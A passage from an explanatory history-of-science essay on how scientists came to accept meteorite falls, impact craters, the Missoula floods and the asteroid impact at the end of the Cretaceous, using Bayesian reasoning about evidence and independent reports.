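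Witnesses with scientific training were also disbelieved. Nicolas Baudin, a professor of physics, had seen the Barbotan fireball while out walking, and in 1796 he published an account of the fall. His editors added a footnote saying that he should have doubted the fact before trying to explain it. They argued that the flash and noise stun people, who assume the fragments have landed nearby, go looking, and pick up any blackish stone. Once the story spreads, they said, the whole district looks for such stones and finds thousands.

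### Chladni's search of the records

Ernst Chladni, a German physicist with a law degree, made his living by touring Europe, giving lectures and playing concerts on an instrument he had invented. In 1793 he asked the Göttingen physicist Georg Lichtenberg what fireballs were. Lichtenberg suggested they might come from outside the atmosphere, and advised him to look up good records of their paths, along with reports of fallen stones.

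Chladni spent three weeks in the Göttingen library and collected reports of 24 well-described fireballs and 18 witnessed falls. The falls dated from about AD 56 to 1785. Witnesses in different countries and centuries described the same things: an explosion in a calm sky, a black crust, a smell of sulphur, and a stone too hot to touch. Chladni, who had trained in law, took this agreement as a sign that they were telling the truth.

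In his 1794 book, Chladni also connected the stones with fireballs, arguing that a fireball is a solid body heated by friction with the air. The French investigator of a 1771 fireball had estimated that it covered 180 miles in about ten seconds, which is roughly the speed of the Earth in its orbit. Chladni reasoned that fireballs must come from space, because the Earth's gravity could not make a body move so fast and because they arrive from every direction. He answered the doctrine that space is empty by arguing that it was as arbitrary to deny that small bodies exist there as to assert it.

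Chladni was right on all these points, but he had never seen a fall himself, and German reviewers objected that he relied on folk tales and took liberties with physics. Marvin judges that the book alone would not have changed scientific opinion, but several well-publicised falls within the next five years helped its case.

The first was at Siena in Italy on 16 June 1794, two months after the book came out. Hundreds of stones fell near a university city in front of many witnesses, and afterwards no one in Italy disputed that stones had fallen. In *Siena, 1794*, Marvin argues that this fall did more than any other to establish meteorites as real. But Vesuvius, some 250 miles away, had begun erupting about eighteen hours earlier, so people could still blame the volcano. That explanation was much harder to apply to a 56-pound stone that fell in Yorkshire in December 1795, or to a shower in December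 1798 near Benares, on the Indian mainland, which has no volcanoes.

### Howard's chemistry

Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society in London, had obtained pieces of the Siena and Yorkshire stones and noticed how alike they looked. When he read a description of the Benares stones, he asked the chemist Edward Howard to analyse his samples. Howard also obtained some of the Benares stones and one that had reportedly fallen in Bohemia in 1753. He presented the results in February 1802, and they were published with contributions from two colleagues in *Experiments and Observations on Certain Stony and Metalline Substances* (Williams, de Bournon and Howard).

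The mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon examined the stones under a lens. Inside the black crust, he found small grey globules, grains of pyrite and specks of metallic iron, held together by an earthy cement. Howard then separated these ingredients and tested each one. He thought the Academy's chemists had made a mistake by analysing the ingredients together, because their percentages then depended on which piece of the stone they took.

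The most striking result was that the metal specks in all four stones were an alloy of iron and nickel. Howard had found that 100 grains of pure iron yield about 145 grains of iron oxide. He dissolved 23 grains of metal from a Benares stone, which would have produced about 33 grains of oxide if it were pure iron, but he got only 24. The rest of the metal was mostly nickel, which he estimated at up to 6½ of the 23 grains.

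Howard also found nickel in several "native irons", lumps of metal discovered far from any known volcano or ancient furnace. One was a 1,600-pound mass from Siberia, which the local people revered as a gift from heaven. He estimated that it was about 17 per cent nickel.

Howard had shown that stones from Yorkshire, Tuscany, Bohemia and India were of one kind, and de Bournon that this kind resembled no known mineral. The stones' composition could not prove that they had fallen, but it undermined the sceptics' explanation that frightened people were picking up whatever dark stone lay nearby, since stones collected that way should have varied with the local rock. Chemists in France obtained similar results within months, and several leading scientists changed their minds. Patrin remained unconvinced, complaining that Howard had not even named the witnesses.

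Scientists also found it easier to believe in falling stones once they had a possible source. Pierre-Simon Laplace and the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot suggested that volcanoes on the Moon might throw stones as far as the Earth. Westrum reports that most scientists had seen no possible explanation before this, although Chladni had already published the correct one. The lunar theory was wrong, but it weakened the objection that stones could not fall from the sky.

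### Biot at L'Aigle

Early in the afternoon of 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle, a town in Normandy about 70 miles from Paris. Soon Parisians were buying "stones from the moon" and singing about them in the streets. The interior minister, Jean-Antoine Chaptal, asked for an official inquiry. Westrum suspects Chaptal may only have wanted to quiet the public excitement.

Biot already believed that stones fell when he went to investigate, so he was not a neutral judge, but his method partly made up for this. According to Cambridge Blog's *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021), he first examined the district's minerals and manufactured objects, which let him judge whether the stones could have been there already. He then took statements from travellers, coachmen, clergymen and professional people. Such varied witnesses were unlikely to share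 one superstition or to have agreed on a story.

His report convinced nearly everyone who still doubted that stones fall from the sky. According to Marvin's history, however, until after 1860 some scientists argued that the stones formed in the atmosphere, and others that they came from lunar volcanoes. That history does not support the claim in Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* that nearly everyone gave meteorites an extraterrestrial origin after L'Aigle. As with Cuvier's lost species, scientists agreed on what had happened long before they agreed on the cause.

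### Did Jefferson call the professors liars?

In December 1807 stones fell at Weston, Connecticut, and the Yale professors Benjamin Silliman and James Kingsley investigated. President Thomas Jefferson supposedly said it was easier to believe that two Yankee professors could lie than that stones could fall from heaven.

The remark is probably not authentic. Monticello's *Who is the liar now?* traces it to a speech that Silliman's son gave in 1874, 67 years after the fall. Even he said only that Jefferson "is reported" to have made it, in language borrowed from David Hume. The son probably meant Hume's essay on miracles, where Hume says that "the knavery and folly of men" are so common that he would sooner blame them than accept a breach of natural law.

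Burke (1986) tells a similar, earlier story in *Cosmic Debris*, in which the scientist Samuel Mitchill lent a senator a sample and an account of the fall to show Jefferson at dinner, and heard afterwards that the president had said "it is all a lie". The quote is second-hand, and Burke leaves open whether Jefferson said it. Jefferson was more careful in his letters. In February 1808 he wrote that facts unlike anything in the known laws of nature need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty", and that he hoped qualified people would establish what had happened.

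The Academy's report, Bertholon's scorn and the reviews of Chladni show that the prevailing view was hostile to the idea that stones fall from the sky. But opinion was never unanimous. In 1766 an Italian abbé, Domenico Troili, defended a fall near Modena as real and attributed it to a volcano. NZ Skeptics' *Who believed stones fall from the sky?* (2007) goes further and calls the evidence for a long rejection "far from convincing", and the famous version does fit a popular story in which scientists stubbornly denied the obvious.

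### The summation effect

Jefferson's standard does not specify how much proof is proportionate. Westrum borrows an answer from the study of nerves. A single impulse reaching the junction between two nerve cells often has no effect, but if a second arrives from another fibre soon afterwards, the two add up and the signal passes on. He calls the equivalent among scientists a "summation effect". One strange report does not persuade them, but two or more independent reports can, especially if they share a detail that the witnesses were unlikely to invent.

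Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, shows why. Suppose a scientist in 1790 puts the odds that stones fall from the sky at 1 to 10,000, and thinks each report is ten times as likely if they do as if they don't. One report raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, a second to 1 to 100, a third to 1 to 10, and a fourth to even. If four journals print the same report, it counts only once, and the odds rise only to 1 to 1,000.

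Each report counts in full only if it is independent of the others, so that whatever misled one witness did not also mislead the next. The three hundred statements from Barbotan were not independent. If Baudin's editors were right about how a fireball affects people, one flash could have produced all of them, and together they would count for little more than one. The editors' mistake was to ignore similar reports from other places.

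A detail shared by several reports is stronger evidence when false reports would rarely contain it. Heat and a smell of sulphur were fairly weak evidence, because anyone who believed in thunderstones might expect them. The nickel in the stones was very strong evidence, since no shepherd or harvester could have known to choose a stone containing it.

Saint-Amans's change of mind followed this pattern. The legal document of 1790 had not persuaded him. In 1802 he read about Howard's work and found that the stones he had received from Barbotan appeared identical to those described. He was still not fully convinced, but he wrote that one must suspend judgement and not rush to call such a thing impossible.

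### How ridicule made falls look rarer

In 1759 John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society, argued that if meteors reached the ground, conclusive evidence would have appeared long ago. He had found "no well-vouched instance". Yet the Society's own journal had printed a report of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica about forty years earlier. Westrum points out that Pringle assumed people who saw a fall would report it and that the report would reach him.

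Many witnesses kept quiet. The Neapolitan professor Domenico Tata obtained a stone that five shepherds had seen fall in 1755, together with a notarised statement. Friends warned him that scholars would mock him, and he published nothing for 39 years, until after the Siena fall. William Bingley, who owned pieces of a stone that fell in Ireland in 1779, waited to report it until 1796, when others had made the subject respectable. Scientists who laughed at the few reports they received therefore helped keep the number low, and then treated the low number as evidence that stones did not fall from the sky.

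The size of this effect depends on how many witnesses stay silent. Suppose witnesses see five stones fall. If each report has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a scientist, the chance that none does is 1 in 100,000, so a lack of reports would be very strong evidence that stones don't fall. If ridicule cuts each report's chance to 10 per cent, scientists will hear of none of the five falls 59 per cent of the time, so a lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

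Westrum thinks scientists' distrust of odd reports usually serves them well, and most thunderstones really were fossils or tools. He came to meteorites after studying reports of sea serpents and unidentified flying objects, which have also been plentiful. The physicist R. V. Jones rejected the reports of flying objects partly because, unlike reports of fallen stones, they shared no unexpected detail.

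## Why geologists resisted sudden catastrophe, 1830 to 1965

After 1803 nearly all scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky. An object large enough to form a crater is just a bigger example, yet geologists argued until 1960 over whether one had formed a famous crater in Arizona. They also took about forty years to agree that sudden floods had carved a large part of Washington State. The sceptics in both disputes were able scientists, and many relied on ways of reasoning that had worked well in geology since the 1830s.

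### What Lyell argued

Charles Lyell, a Scottish lawyer who had turned to geology, published *Principles of Geology* in three volumes between 1830 and 1833. He proposed to explain past changes in the Earth's surface "by reference to causes now in operation". Darwin Online's *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology* traces this idea to the earlier Scottish writers James Hutton and John Playfair, and says that geologists already accepted it as their starting point by 1830. The Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick had recently stated a similar rule, according to a history from the Geological Society of London (1907), and he praised Lyell's first volume.

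Lyell went further than this shared rule. In a January 1829 letter, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Sir Charles Lyell Quotes on Geology*, he wrote that only the causes acting now had ever acted, and that they "never acted with different degrees of energy". On this view, ancient earthquakes and floods were no stronger than modern ones.

Charles Lyell wanted to stop geologists from explaining the past by forces that nobody had observed. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell recorded the reasoning behind many of these explanations. Geologists thought that whatever had raised the Alps and the Andes must have been very different from anything now at work, and the abrupt change in fossils from one formation to the next seemed to confirm this. Cuvier's catastrophes were an explanation of this kind. Lyell replied that ordinary changes could raise mountains given enough time.

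Lyell found some of his best evidence in Sicily, where marine strata containing shells like those of living species had risen far above the sea. Whewell, in *Two Antagonist Doctrines of Geology*, inferred that these rocks had convinced Lyell that geologists would never have generally accepted catastrophes if they had first formed their opinions there. Whewell wrote that in Sicily the boundary between the present and an earlier world "crumbled away". He also named Lyell's doctrine uniformitarianism, as Wilson notes in *Uniformitarianism and Actualism*.

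### Four claims under one name

In 1965 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that geologists were using Whewell's word for two different things. Extinct's *Lyell Interrupted* gives his definitions. "Methodological" uniformitarianism is the assumption that the laws of nature do not vary in space or time. "Substantive" uniformitarianism is a testable theory that rates of change, or conditions on the Earth, have stayed the same. In a book of 1987, which Geology Wiki summarises, Gould divided Lyell's doctrine into four claims, much as the historian Martin Rudwick had done before him:

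- The laws of nature have always been the same.
- Geologists should explain the past by kinds of cause they can observe today, as long as those are sufficient.
- Those causes have always worked at about the same rate.
- The Earth has no overall direction of change, and its conditions vary around a steady state.

The first two are rules of method. A geologist can't use a rock to confirm that the laws of physics were the same when it formed, because learning anything from the rock requires assuming that they were. The other two are claims about the Earth that could be false. For example, if floods were once a hundred times larger than any on record, rates have not been constant.

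Lyell's claim that the Earth's history had no direction failed first. He had imagined in the *Principles* that the iguanodon might return to the woods if an earlier climate came back. This was a late form of plenitude, in which lost kinds recur. But the fossil record continued to show new groups appearing in a definite order, and by the late 1860s Lyell had largely given up the claim.

The claim about rates lasted much longer, partly because it is easy to confuse with the rule about known causes. A giant flood obeys the laws of physics and differs only in size from the floods people have seen when lakes burst their dams. A geologist who dismissed such a flood as unscientific was treating a claim about the Earth as if it were a rule of method. Whewell had objected to this in Lyell's lifetime. He wrote that if the evidence indicated that a mountain chain had risen suddenly, the duty to try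 known causes first was a poor excuse for explaining it with unlimited time and ten thousand earthquakes.

A short human record is also weak evidence of how often rare events happen. If a kind of disaster happens once every 10,000 years on average, there is about a 98 per cent chance that 200 years of careful observation will include none.

### Why the rule was useful

Lyell's approach limited speculation. The past could have differed from the present in endless ways, so a geologist who is free to invent forces can explain anything. Geologists can also study causes now at work directly. For example, they can measure how much mud a river carries and calculate how long the mud would take to fill a valley.

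The approach had also led geologists to reject earlier theories of great floods. In the early nineteenth century, many geologists thought a flood had scattered the gravel and boulders across northern Europe and North America. Glaciers, which geologists could study in the Alps, explained these deposits better. In 1882 the Yale geologist James Dana attributed the landforms of the Connecticut valley to an immense flood from a melting ice sheet. Half a century later Richard Foster Flint, also at Yale, made part of his reputation by showing that Dana was wrong and that masses of stagnant ice had shaped the valley.

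Geologists in the 1920s therefore had good reason to put low prior odds on any new claim of a giant flood. Olsen (1986) points out in *Impact Theory* that most geologists and biologists never denied that rare catastrophes had played some part in the history of life. They disagreed about how large that part was and how much evidence each case needed.

### Gilbert's search for a buried star

Meteor Crater is a bowl in the Arizona desert about three-quarters of a mile wide and almost 600 feet deep from rim to floor. It lies in limestone and sandstone and contains no volcanic rock. In 1886 shepherds found pieces of metallic iron nearby, and in 1891 the mineralogist A. E. Foote announced that the iron was meteoric.

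Grove Karl Gilbert, a leading geologist at the US Geological Survey, heard Foote's paper and immediately suspected that a much larger body from the same shower had made the crater. He had already wondered what would happen if a small "star", as he called it, struck the Earth. *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896) describes how he tested the idea.

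The main alternative to an impact came from Gilbert's colleague Willard Johnson, who thought that volcanic heat had turned underground water into steam, which then exploded. If so, the meteoric iron lay around the crater by coincidence, and Gilbert estimated the odds against that as at least 800 to 1. He correctly added that this did not make an impact 800 times as probable as a steam explosion. In Bayes' rule, 800 is a likelihood ratio, which must be multiplied by the prior odds.

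Gilbert reasoned that if a meteorite had made the crater, it must still lie underneath, and he could test this in two ways. The rim consists of rock from the hole, so if a meteorite partly filled the hole, the rim should have a larger volume than the space that remained. And if the meteorite was iron, like the fragments, it should deflect a compass.

Gilbert spent two weeks at the crater with Marcus Baker, an expert in magnetic surveys. They mapped it in detail and reconstructed the original surface of the plain. They found that the hollow and the rim each had volumes of 82 million cubic yards. Based on experiments firing clay balls at a clay target, Gilbert thought the projectile had probably been about 1,500 feet wide, which would have added some 60 million cubic yards. The magnetic readings varied by no more than the instruments' margin of error. After testing the instruments' sensitivity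 beside iron cannon of known weight, Gilbert calculated that a 1,500-foot ball of iron would have to lie at least 50 miles down to escape detection.

Gilbert had at first favoured the impact theory, but he dropped it because it failed his tests, and accepted that a steam explosion had made the Arizona crater. The steam theory had good support. In 1888 steam had torn open the Japanese volcano Bandai, leaving a crater with nineteen times the volume of the one in Arizona, and hundreds of old volcanic vents lay within 50 miles of the Arizona crater. Gilbert was not defending gradualism, since a steam explosion is as sudden as an impact.

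Gilbert's tests were careful, but he assumed that the meteorite had survived the impact. Clay balls stick in a clay target because they move slowly. A meteorite travelling at 12 kilometres a second carries about 72 million joules per kilogram, some 17 times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. When it hits rock, it breaks up, and much of it melts or vaporises. The energy blows out a crater many times wider than the meteorite, so an impact need not leave a large mass behind. Gilbert's negative results were therefore nearly as likely after an impact as after a steam explosion, and should hardly have changed the odds between the two explanations.

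Edwin Howell, a listener who had handled much of the iron, raised a related doubt at the time. He noticed that every piece was complete, not a fragment of a larger one, and suggested that the pieces had been embedded in a mass of stone or iron sulphide, which would barely affect a compass. He also thought the shock might have compressed the rock below. Gilbert reported both objections in full and conceded that they unsettled his conclusion.

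### Barringer, bomb craters and coesite

Daniel Barringer, a mining engineer, was sure that a meteorite had made the crater and that it lay below the floor, where he could dig it up and sell it. He took out a mining claim and founded the Standard Iron Company, which had not produced a ton of ore twenty years later, according to Earth Magazine's *Mineral discovery ends Meteor Crater debate*. Barringer was right about the impact, but he shared Gilbert's mistake about what happens to the meteorite. His failure to find the iron therefore looked like more evidence against him.

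The rocks beneath the crater provided better evidence. In 1908 the geologist George Merrill pointed out that these beds were undisturbed, according to Crater Explorer's *Barringer Impact Crater*. A steam explosion from below should have broken them, so the force had probably come from above.

Nuclear weapons tests later provided the comparison that Gilbert had lacked. In the 1950s Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist at the Geological Survey, studied craters that buried nuclear devices had left in Nevada. The explosion that made one of them, Teapot Ess, had peeled back the layers of ground and laid them upside down around the rim. Shoemaker mapped the same reversed order of layers at Meteor Crater. The bomb craters showed that a sudden release of energy at a shallow depth can dig a wide, regular crater without leaving a large object in it, but not whether the energy at Meteor Crater had come from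 a meteorite or from steam.

The mineral coesite settled that question. In 1953 the chemist Loring Coes made it by squeezing silica, the substance of quartz, into a new, denser form. According to United States Meteorite Impact Craters, he realised at once that it could record the pressure a rock had experienced. Chao, Shoemaker and Madsen (1960) reported in *First natural occurrence of coesite* that the mineral was abundant in the crushed sandstone at Meteor Crater.

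Coesite forms only at pressures of roughly 20,000 atmospheres or more. Three hundred feet of rock exerts about 20 atmospheres. Even allowing for the strength of the rock, trapped steam would burst out long before it reached a few hundred atmospheres. Rocks do reach the pressure needed for coesite about 70 kilometres underground, and geologists have since found it in rocks that came up from great depths. But the Arizona sandstone had never been anywhere near that deep, so only the shock of a very fast collision could have produced coesite in it.

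Geologists could now test other suspected craters for impact without looking for a buried meteorite. *Coesite from Wabar crater, near Al Hadida, Arabia* (Chao, Fahey and Littler, 1961) reported the mineral at a crater only 300 feet wide. Minerals altered by shock later helped show that an asteroid had struck at the end of the Cretaceous.

### Bretz's flood

In eastern Washington, long strips of bare black basalt cut through hills of deep, wind-blown soil. Local people called this country scabland. J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, began taking students there in 1922.

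In *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau*, Bretz (1923) described a landscape that ordinary rivers could not easily have formed. Channels divided and rejoined, and some crossed the ridges between valleys. Several ended at dry cliffs, up to 400 feet high, that had once been waterfalls. Isolated hills of soil came to a point facing upstream. Mounds of gravel lay on the sheltered side of obstacles, like the bars on a river bed but as large as hills. Bretz concluded that meltwater from an ice sheet had overflowed the valleys and swept about 3,000 square miles of the plateau.

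Bretz's position helped him publish. Baker (2008), in *The Spokane Flood debates*, notes that Bretz avoided mentioning catastrophe in a paper earlier that year. The bolder paper appeared after he had gained tenure and joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Geology*. Baker (2023), in *J Harlen Bretz the cataclysmic Late Pleistocene mega flooding origin*, adds that the editorial post let him approve the paper himself.

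Bretz then said his hypothesis would be wrong if the Snake and Columbia valleys, into which all the channels drained, bore no signs of a great flood. In *The Spokane Flood Beyond the Channeled Scablands* (1925), he reported following such signs all the way to Portland, Oregon. The water had risen 750 feet above the present river at Wallula Gateway, a gap that all of it had to pass through. A colleague calculated a flow there of 39 cubic miles a day, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)*. Bretz did not know where so much water had come from, but he suggested a sudden warming, or a volcanic eruption beneath the ice sheet like those that cause floods in Iceland.

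### The meeting of January 1927

The Geological Society of Washington invited Bretz to present his flood hypothesis at the Cosmos Club on 12 January 1927. The society's *Meeting 423* records an attendance of 37, and most of the attendees worked for the Geological Survey. After he spoke, several delivered criticisms they had prepared.

W. C. Alden, a senior Survey geologist who had never visited the region, objected to the quantity of water and the short time Bretz allowed. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warm spell nor a volcano under the ice could have supplied the flow. G. R. Mansfield doubted that water could cut basalt so quickly. Oscar Meinzer thought the Columbia River, swollen with meltwater, could have eroded the rock over a longer period. One difficulty for his explanation was a basin with four outlets at about the same height, which suggested that water had poured through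 them together. Meinzer proposed that the river had cut them one at a time and that later movements of the Earth had happened to bring them level.

Some of Bretz's critics knew the region first-hand. Meinzer had worked there, and McKnight (1927), in *The Spokane Flood*, drew on two summers of mapping there. A popular account, Famous Scientists' *J Harlen Bretz*, portrays the critics as refusing to look at the evidence, which is fair to Alden but not to Meinzer or McKnight. McKnight focused on a channel whose mouth hangs high above the Columbia. Bretz took the height of the mouth as a sign of how high the flooded river had stood, but McKnight argued that the river had since moved sideways and cut deeper. Bretz (1927) replied, in a paper also called *The Spokane Flood*, that such a shift would have destroyed gravel bars 100 to 150 feet high that still stood in the river's path. He also said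 that he had proposed the flood "only after much hesitation", and asked for someone without a preconception to study the ridge crossings.

Baker argues that geologists resisted because Lyell's version of uniformitarianism artificially limited what they would consider. This explains some of the hostility, but not all the objections. Bretz's flood required an enormous amount of water, and Gilluly's objection that the proposed sources could not provide it was a good one regardless of what he thought of Lyell.

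### Pardee's lake and the giant ripples

Joseph Pardee, a Survey geologist who was at the meeting, knew of a possible source. In 1910 he had described Glacial Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in the valleys of western Montana. A tongue of the ice sheet had dammed it, and it held about 500 cubic miles of water. Pardee wrote to Bretz in 1925 to suggest that the flood had come from this lake. Bretz resisted the idea at first because he thought the lake was too small and had formed after the flood.

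Pardee said little in public. His supervisor, Alden, had warned in a 1922 memorandum that Pardee's scabland findings required caution. Bretz later suspected that Alden had talked Pardee out of the flood hypothesis, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Bretz had adopted Lake Missoula as the flood's source by 1928 and soon proposed it in public, although *University of Chicago Magazine* credits Pardee with discovering the source in 1940. The lake's volume agreed fairly well with the estimated flow, since 500 cubic miles of water would take about 13 days to pass Wallula at 39 cubic miles a day. In *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland* (1969), Bretz acknowledged that not all of the lake could have crossed the plateau, because the lake's floor was lower than the heads of most of the channels.

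Even with a source, the flood remained controversial. In 1938 Flint, who had refuted Dana's flood in Connecticut, published the most serious alternative. He argued that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had first filled the valleys with gravel until the water ran high enough to spill over the ridges. In his view, the streams later cut down through the gravel, and Bretz's bars were what remained of it. Ira Allison, an Oregon geologist who had his own theory of floods behind ice jams, objected that leisurely streams could not have carved such deep channels in solid rock.

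Bretz still had no direct evidence that the lake had emptied suddenly. Pardee supplied it in June 1940, at a scientific meeting in Seattle. He had found ridges of coarse gravel, up to 50 feet high and up to 500 feet apart, on the floor of a basin the lake had once covered. They were shaped like the ripples a current makes in sand, and only a deep, very fast current could have built them that large. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience immediately connected it with the scabland. On the field trip that followed, Flint led the group to sites he had chosen to illustrate his own theory, but at each one other geologists explained how a flood could have produced it.

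In 1952 Bretz, by then about seventy, returned to the scabland with two colleagues. One of them, H. T. U. Smith, had the job of doubting every interpretation. A government irrigation project had produced new maps, excavations and aerial photographs. The photographs showed giant ripples at about a dozen places where sagebrush had made them hard to recognise from the ground. One set lay on a surface that Flint had identified as a river terrace. The team's 1956 report persuaded most remaining sceptics. In it, the team also revised Bretz's hypothesis to account for the ice dam forming and bursting several times. In 1965 an international party of geologists toured the region and sent Bretz a telegram that ended, "We are now all catastrophists."

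### What a missing mechanism cost

Because Bretz had not identified a source for the water, his critics could accept much of what he had seen and still reject the flood. This was a fair objection but weak evidence against him, since Gilluly had ruled out two sources and nobody had shown that there were no others. By about 1930 Bretz could point to Lake Missoula as the source, but he waited another decade for signs that it had drained suddenly, and more than two decades for ripples in the scabland itself.

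A wrong assumption about what becomes of a large meteorite misled Gilbert at Meteor Crater. If he had admitted that he did not know, the missing iron would have been weak evidence against an impact, and his 800-to-1 argument would have stood. He knew that scientists sometimes accept a cause before they understand how it works. In the same address, he recalled that many had attributed the strangely coloured skies of 1883 to the eruption of Krakatoa before anyone could explain the connection.

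Gilbert and Flint also relied on comparisons that later proved to be evidence against them. Gilbert supported the steam theory by pointing to Lonar Lake in India, a round hollow that geologists had declared could only be volcanic. It is now a recognised impact crater. Flint cited similar scabland along the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed an unusual flood. In 1968 the geologist Harold Malde showed that a flood from a different ice-age lake had scoured that valley too. Impacts and giant floods had seemed unprecedented partly because geologists had attributed earlier examples to other causes.

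## The evidence that an asteroid ended the Cretaceous, 1980 to 2026

By the late 1960s geologists accepted that meteorites can blast out craters and that a sudden flood can reshape a region, but as far as anyone knew, no such event had done lasting damage to life. In 1980 a team in California proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period and caused the mass extinction in which the dinosaurs disappeared. The impact and its role in the extinction need separate evidence, because an asteroid could have struck without killing off many species. The evidence for the impact became strong first.

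Geologists call the rock layer that marks the end of the Cretaceous the K–Pg boundary, or the K–T boundary in older papers. They now date it to about 66 million years ago.

### Measuring iridium at Gubbio

Near Gubbio, in central Italy, a gorge cuts through limestone that formed on a deep sea floor. Below the K–Pg boundary, the rock is full of the shells of foraminifera, single-celled organisms that float near the surface of the ocean. The large shells disappear abruptly at a layer of clay about one centimetre thick. Walter Alvarez, a geologist who had worked in the gorge for several years, told his father Luis, a physicist, about the clay, and they set out to learn how long the layer had taken to form.

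They planned to use iridium, a metal related to platinum, as a clock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because it mixes readily with molten iron, which carried most of it into the core when the young Earth melted. Meteorites kept theirs, and contain about ten thousand times as much as the crust. Meteorite dust constantly settles on the sea floor. If it settles at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in a layer should show how long the layer took to build up. Luis Alvarez later admitted in *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts* (1987) that this plan was mistaken.

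The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel bombarded the samples with neutrons, which make some atoms radioactive, and identified each element by the gamma rays it gave off. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) reported the results for 28 elements. Across the boundary, 27 of them varied in similar ways, and none of those 27 doubled relative to the average pattern. Iridium rose about 30-fold, from 0.3 parts per billion to 9.1. Two thinner clay layers lower in the gorge contained no detectable iridium, so the presence of clay alone does not explain the increase.

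The team then looked for the same rise elsewhere. Iridium increased at the boundary by a factor of about 160 at Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen, and about 20 at Woodside Creek in New Zealand.

Ordinary sources could not easily supply this much iridium. Iridium from the Earth's crust would have come with far more of the other 27 elements than the team found. The shallow sea that once covered Denmark could have held at most 4 billionths of a gram of iridium above each square centimetre of its floor, whereas one centimetre of the Danish clay contained about 72 billionths. The team could not rule out that currents had swept away the clay and left the iridium-bearing grains behind, but thought this too contrived because the currents would have needed exactly the right speed in both Italy and Denmark at the moment of the extinction.

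### Ruling out a supernova

Other scientists had already suggested that a supernova, an exploding star, caused the extinction. The team calculated from the iridium at Gubbio that the star would have been only about a tenth of a light-year away. The chance of a supernova that close in the last 100 million years was about one in a billion. They still took the idea seriously because they could test it.

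A supernova should scatter about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand atoms of iridium. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.5 million years, so the Earth's original supply is long gone, but about half of what arrived 65 million years ago should remain. The team found none in the Gubbio clay, although they could have detected less than a tenth of the expected amount. They did not consider this conclusive, because chemical changes in the ocean might have removed the plutonium.

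A better test compared iridium's two stable forms, iridium-191 and iridium-193, which occur throughout the Solar System in a ratio of about 37 to 63. A single supernova could produce a ratio that differed from this by up to a factor of two. The ratio in the boundary clay differed from that of ordinary iridium by 0.03 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.65 per cent, so the iridium had almost certainly come from within the Solar System.

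### From iridium to an asteroid

Alvarez and colleagues calculated the size of the asteroid from the amount of iridium that had settled on each square centimetre of the Earth:

M = sA / f

Here M is the mass of the asteroid, s is the iridium per square centimetre at Gubbio (8 × 10⁻⁹ grams), A is the surface area of the Earth (about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres), and f is the fraction of iridium in a common type of meteorite (0.5 × 10⁻⁶). These rounded figures give about 8 × 10¹⁶ grams, close to the 7.4 × 10¹⁶ the team published.

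The team assumed that only part of the asteroid's material had spread around the world. They estimated the fraction from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which threw out about 18 cubic kilometres of material, of which about 4 reached the stratosphere. Dividing the 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams that spread worldwide by this fraction, 0.22, gives 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams for the whole asteroid. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is 6.6 kilometres wide. The Danish clay held about ten times as much iridium, which gives a width of 14 kilometres.

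The team acknowledged that the Krakatoa fraction was little better than a guess. But diameter is proportional to the cube root of mass, so even a tenfold error in the mass changes the diameter by a factor of only 2.2.

They also estimated the diameter in three other ways. Astronomers' counts of asteroids suggested that one at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about every 100 million years, roughly as often as mass extinctions occur. For this estimate, the team assumed that impacts had caused the other mass extinctions too, but geologists still have no comparable evidence of that. If the boundary clay was fallen dust, its thickness implied an asteroid 7.5 kilometres wide, though the team reused the Krakatoa fraction to calculate this. The amount of dust needed to darken the sky gave only a rough check. The team settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

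By December 1986, when Luis Alvarez gave the lecture on which his 1987 paper is based, researchers had found the iridium excess at about 75 places. He put the worldwide total at half a million tons of iridium, which implies an asteroid close to 10 kilometres wide, without any correction based on Krakatoa.

### Dust, darkness and hunger

An asteroid of this size, travelling at 25 kilometres a second, would have released as much energy as 100 million megatons of TNT. The team estimated it would have thrown up about 60 times its own mass in crushed rock. Krakatoa's dust had stayed in the stratosphere for more than two years, and the asteroid would have put about a thousand times as much dust there. By their rough calculation, daylight would have been about a tenth as bright as a full moon for several years, too dark for photosynthesis.

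This mechanism explained much about which species died. Most floating algae vanished, and so did many of the animals that depended on them, including ammonites (shelled relatives of squid) and marine reptiles. Land plants could grow back from seeds and roots, but large plant-eaters would have starved in the meantime, followed by the animals that ate them. No land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms is known to have survived. Small mammals could have lived on insects and rotting vegetation.

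One piece of evidence did not fit, because it suggested that the dinosaurs had outlived the plankton. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rocks record its direction as they form. The plankton at Gubbio had died out while the field was reversed, but the highest dinosaur fossils in the San Juan Basin of New Mexico seemed to lie in rocks from the next period of normal polarity. The team described the problem in their paper and predicted that this dating would prove wrong.

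### Predictions and tests

In his lecture, Luis Alvarez set out what researchers should find if the hypothesis was correct. For example, if mass extinctions by impact are rare, large iridium peaks should be rare too. Frank Kyte and John Wasson measured iridium in a core from the Pacific floor covering 34 million years and found only one obvious peak, at the K–Pg boundary.

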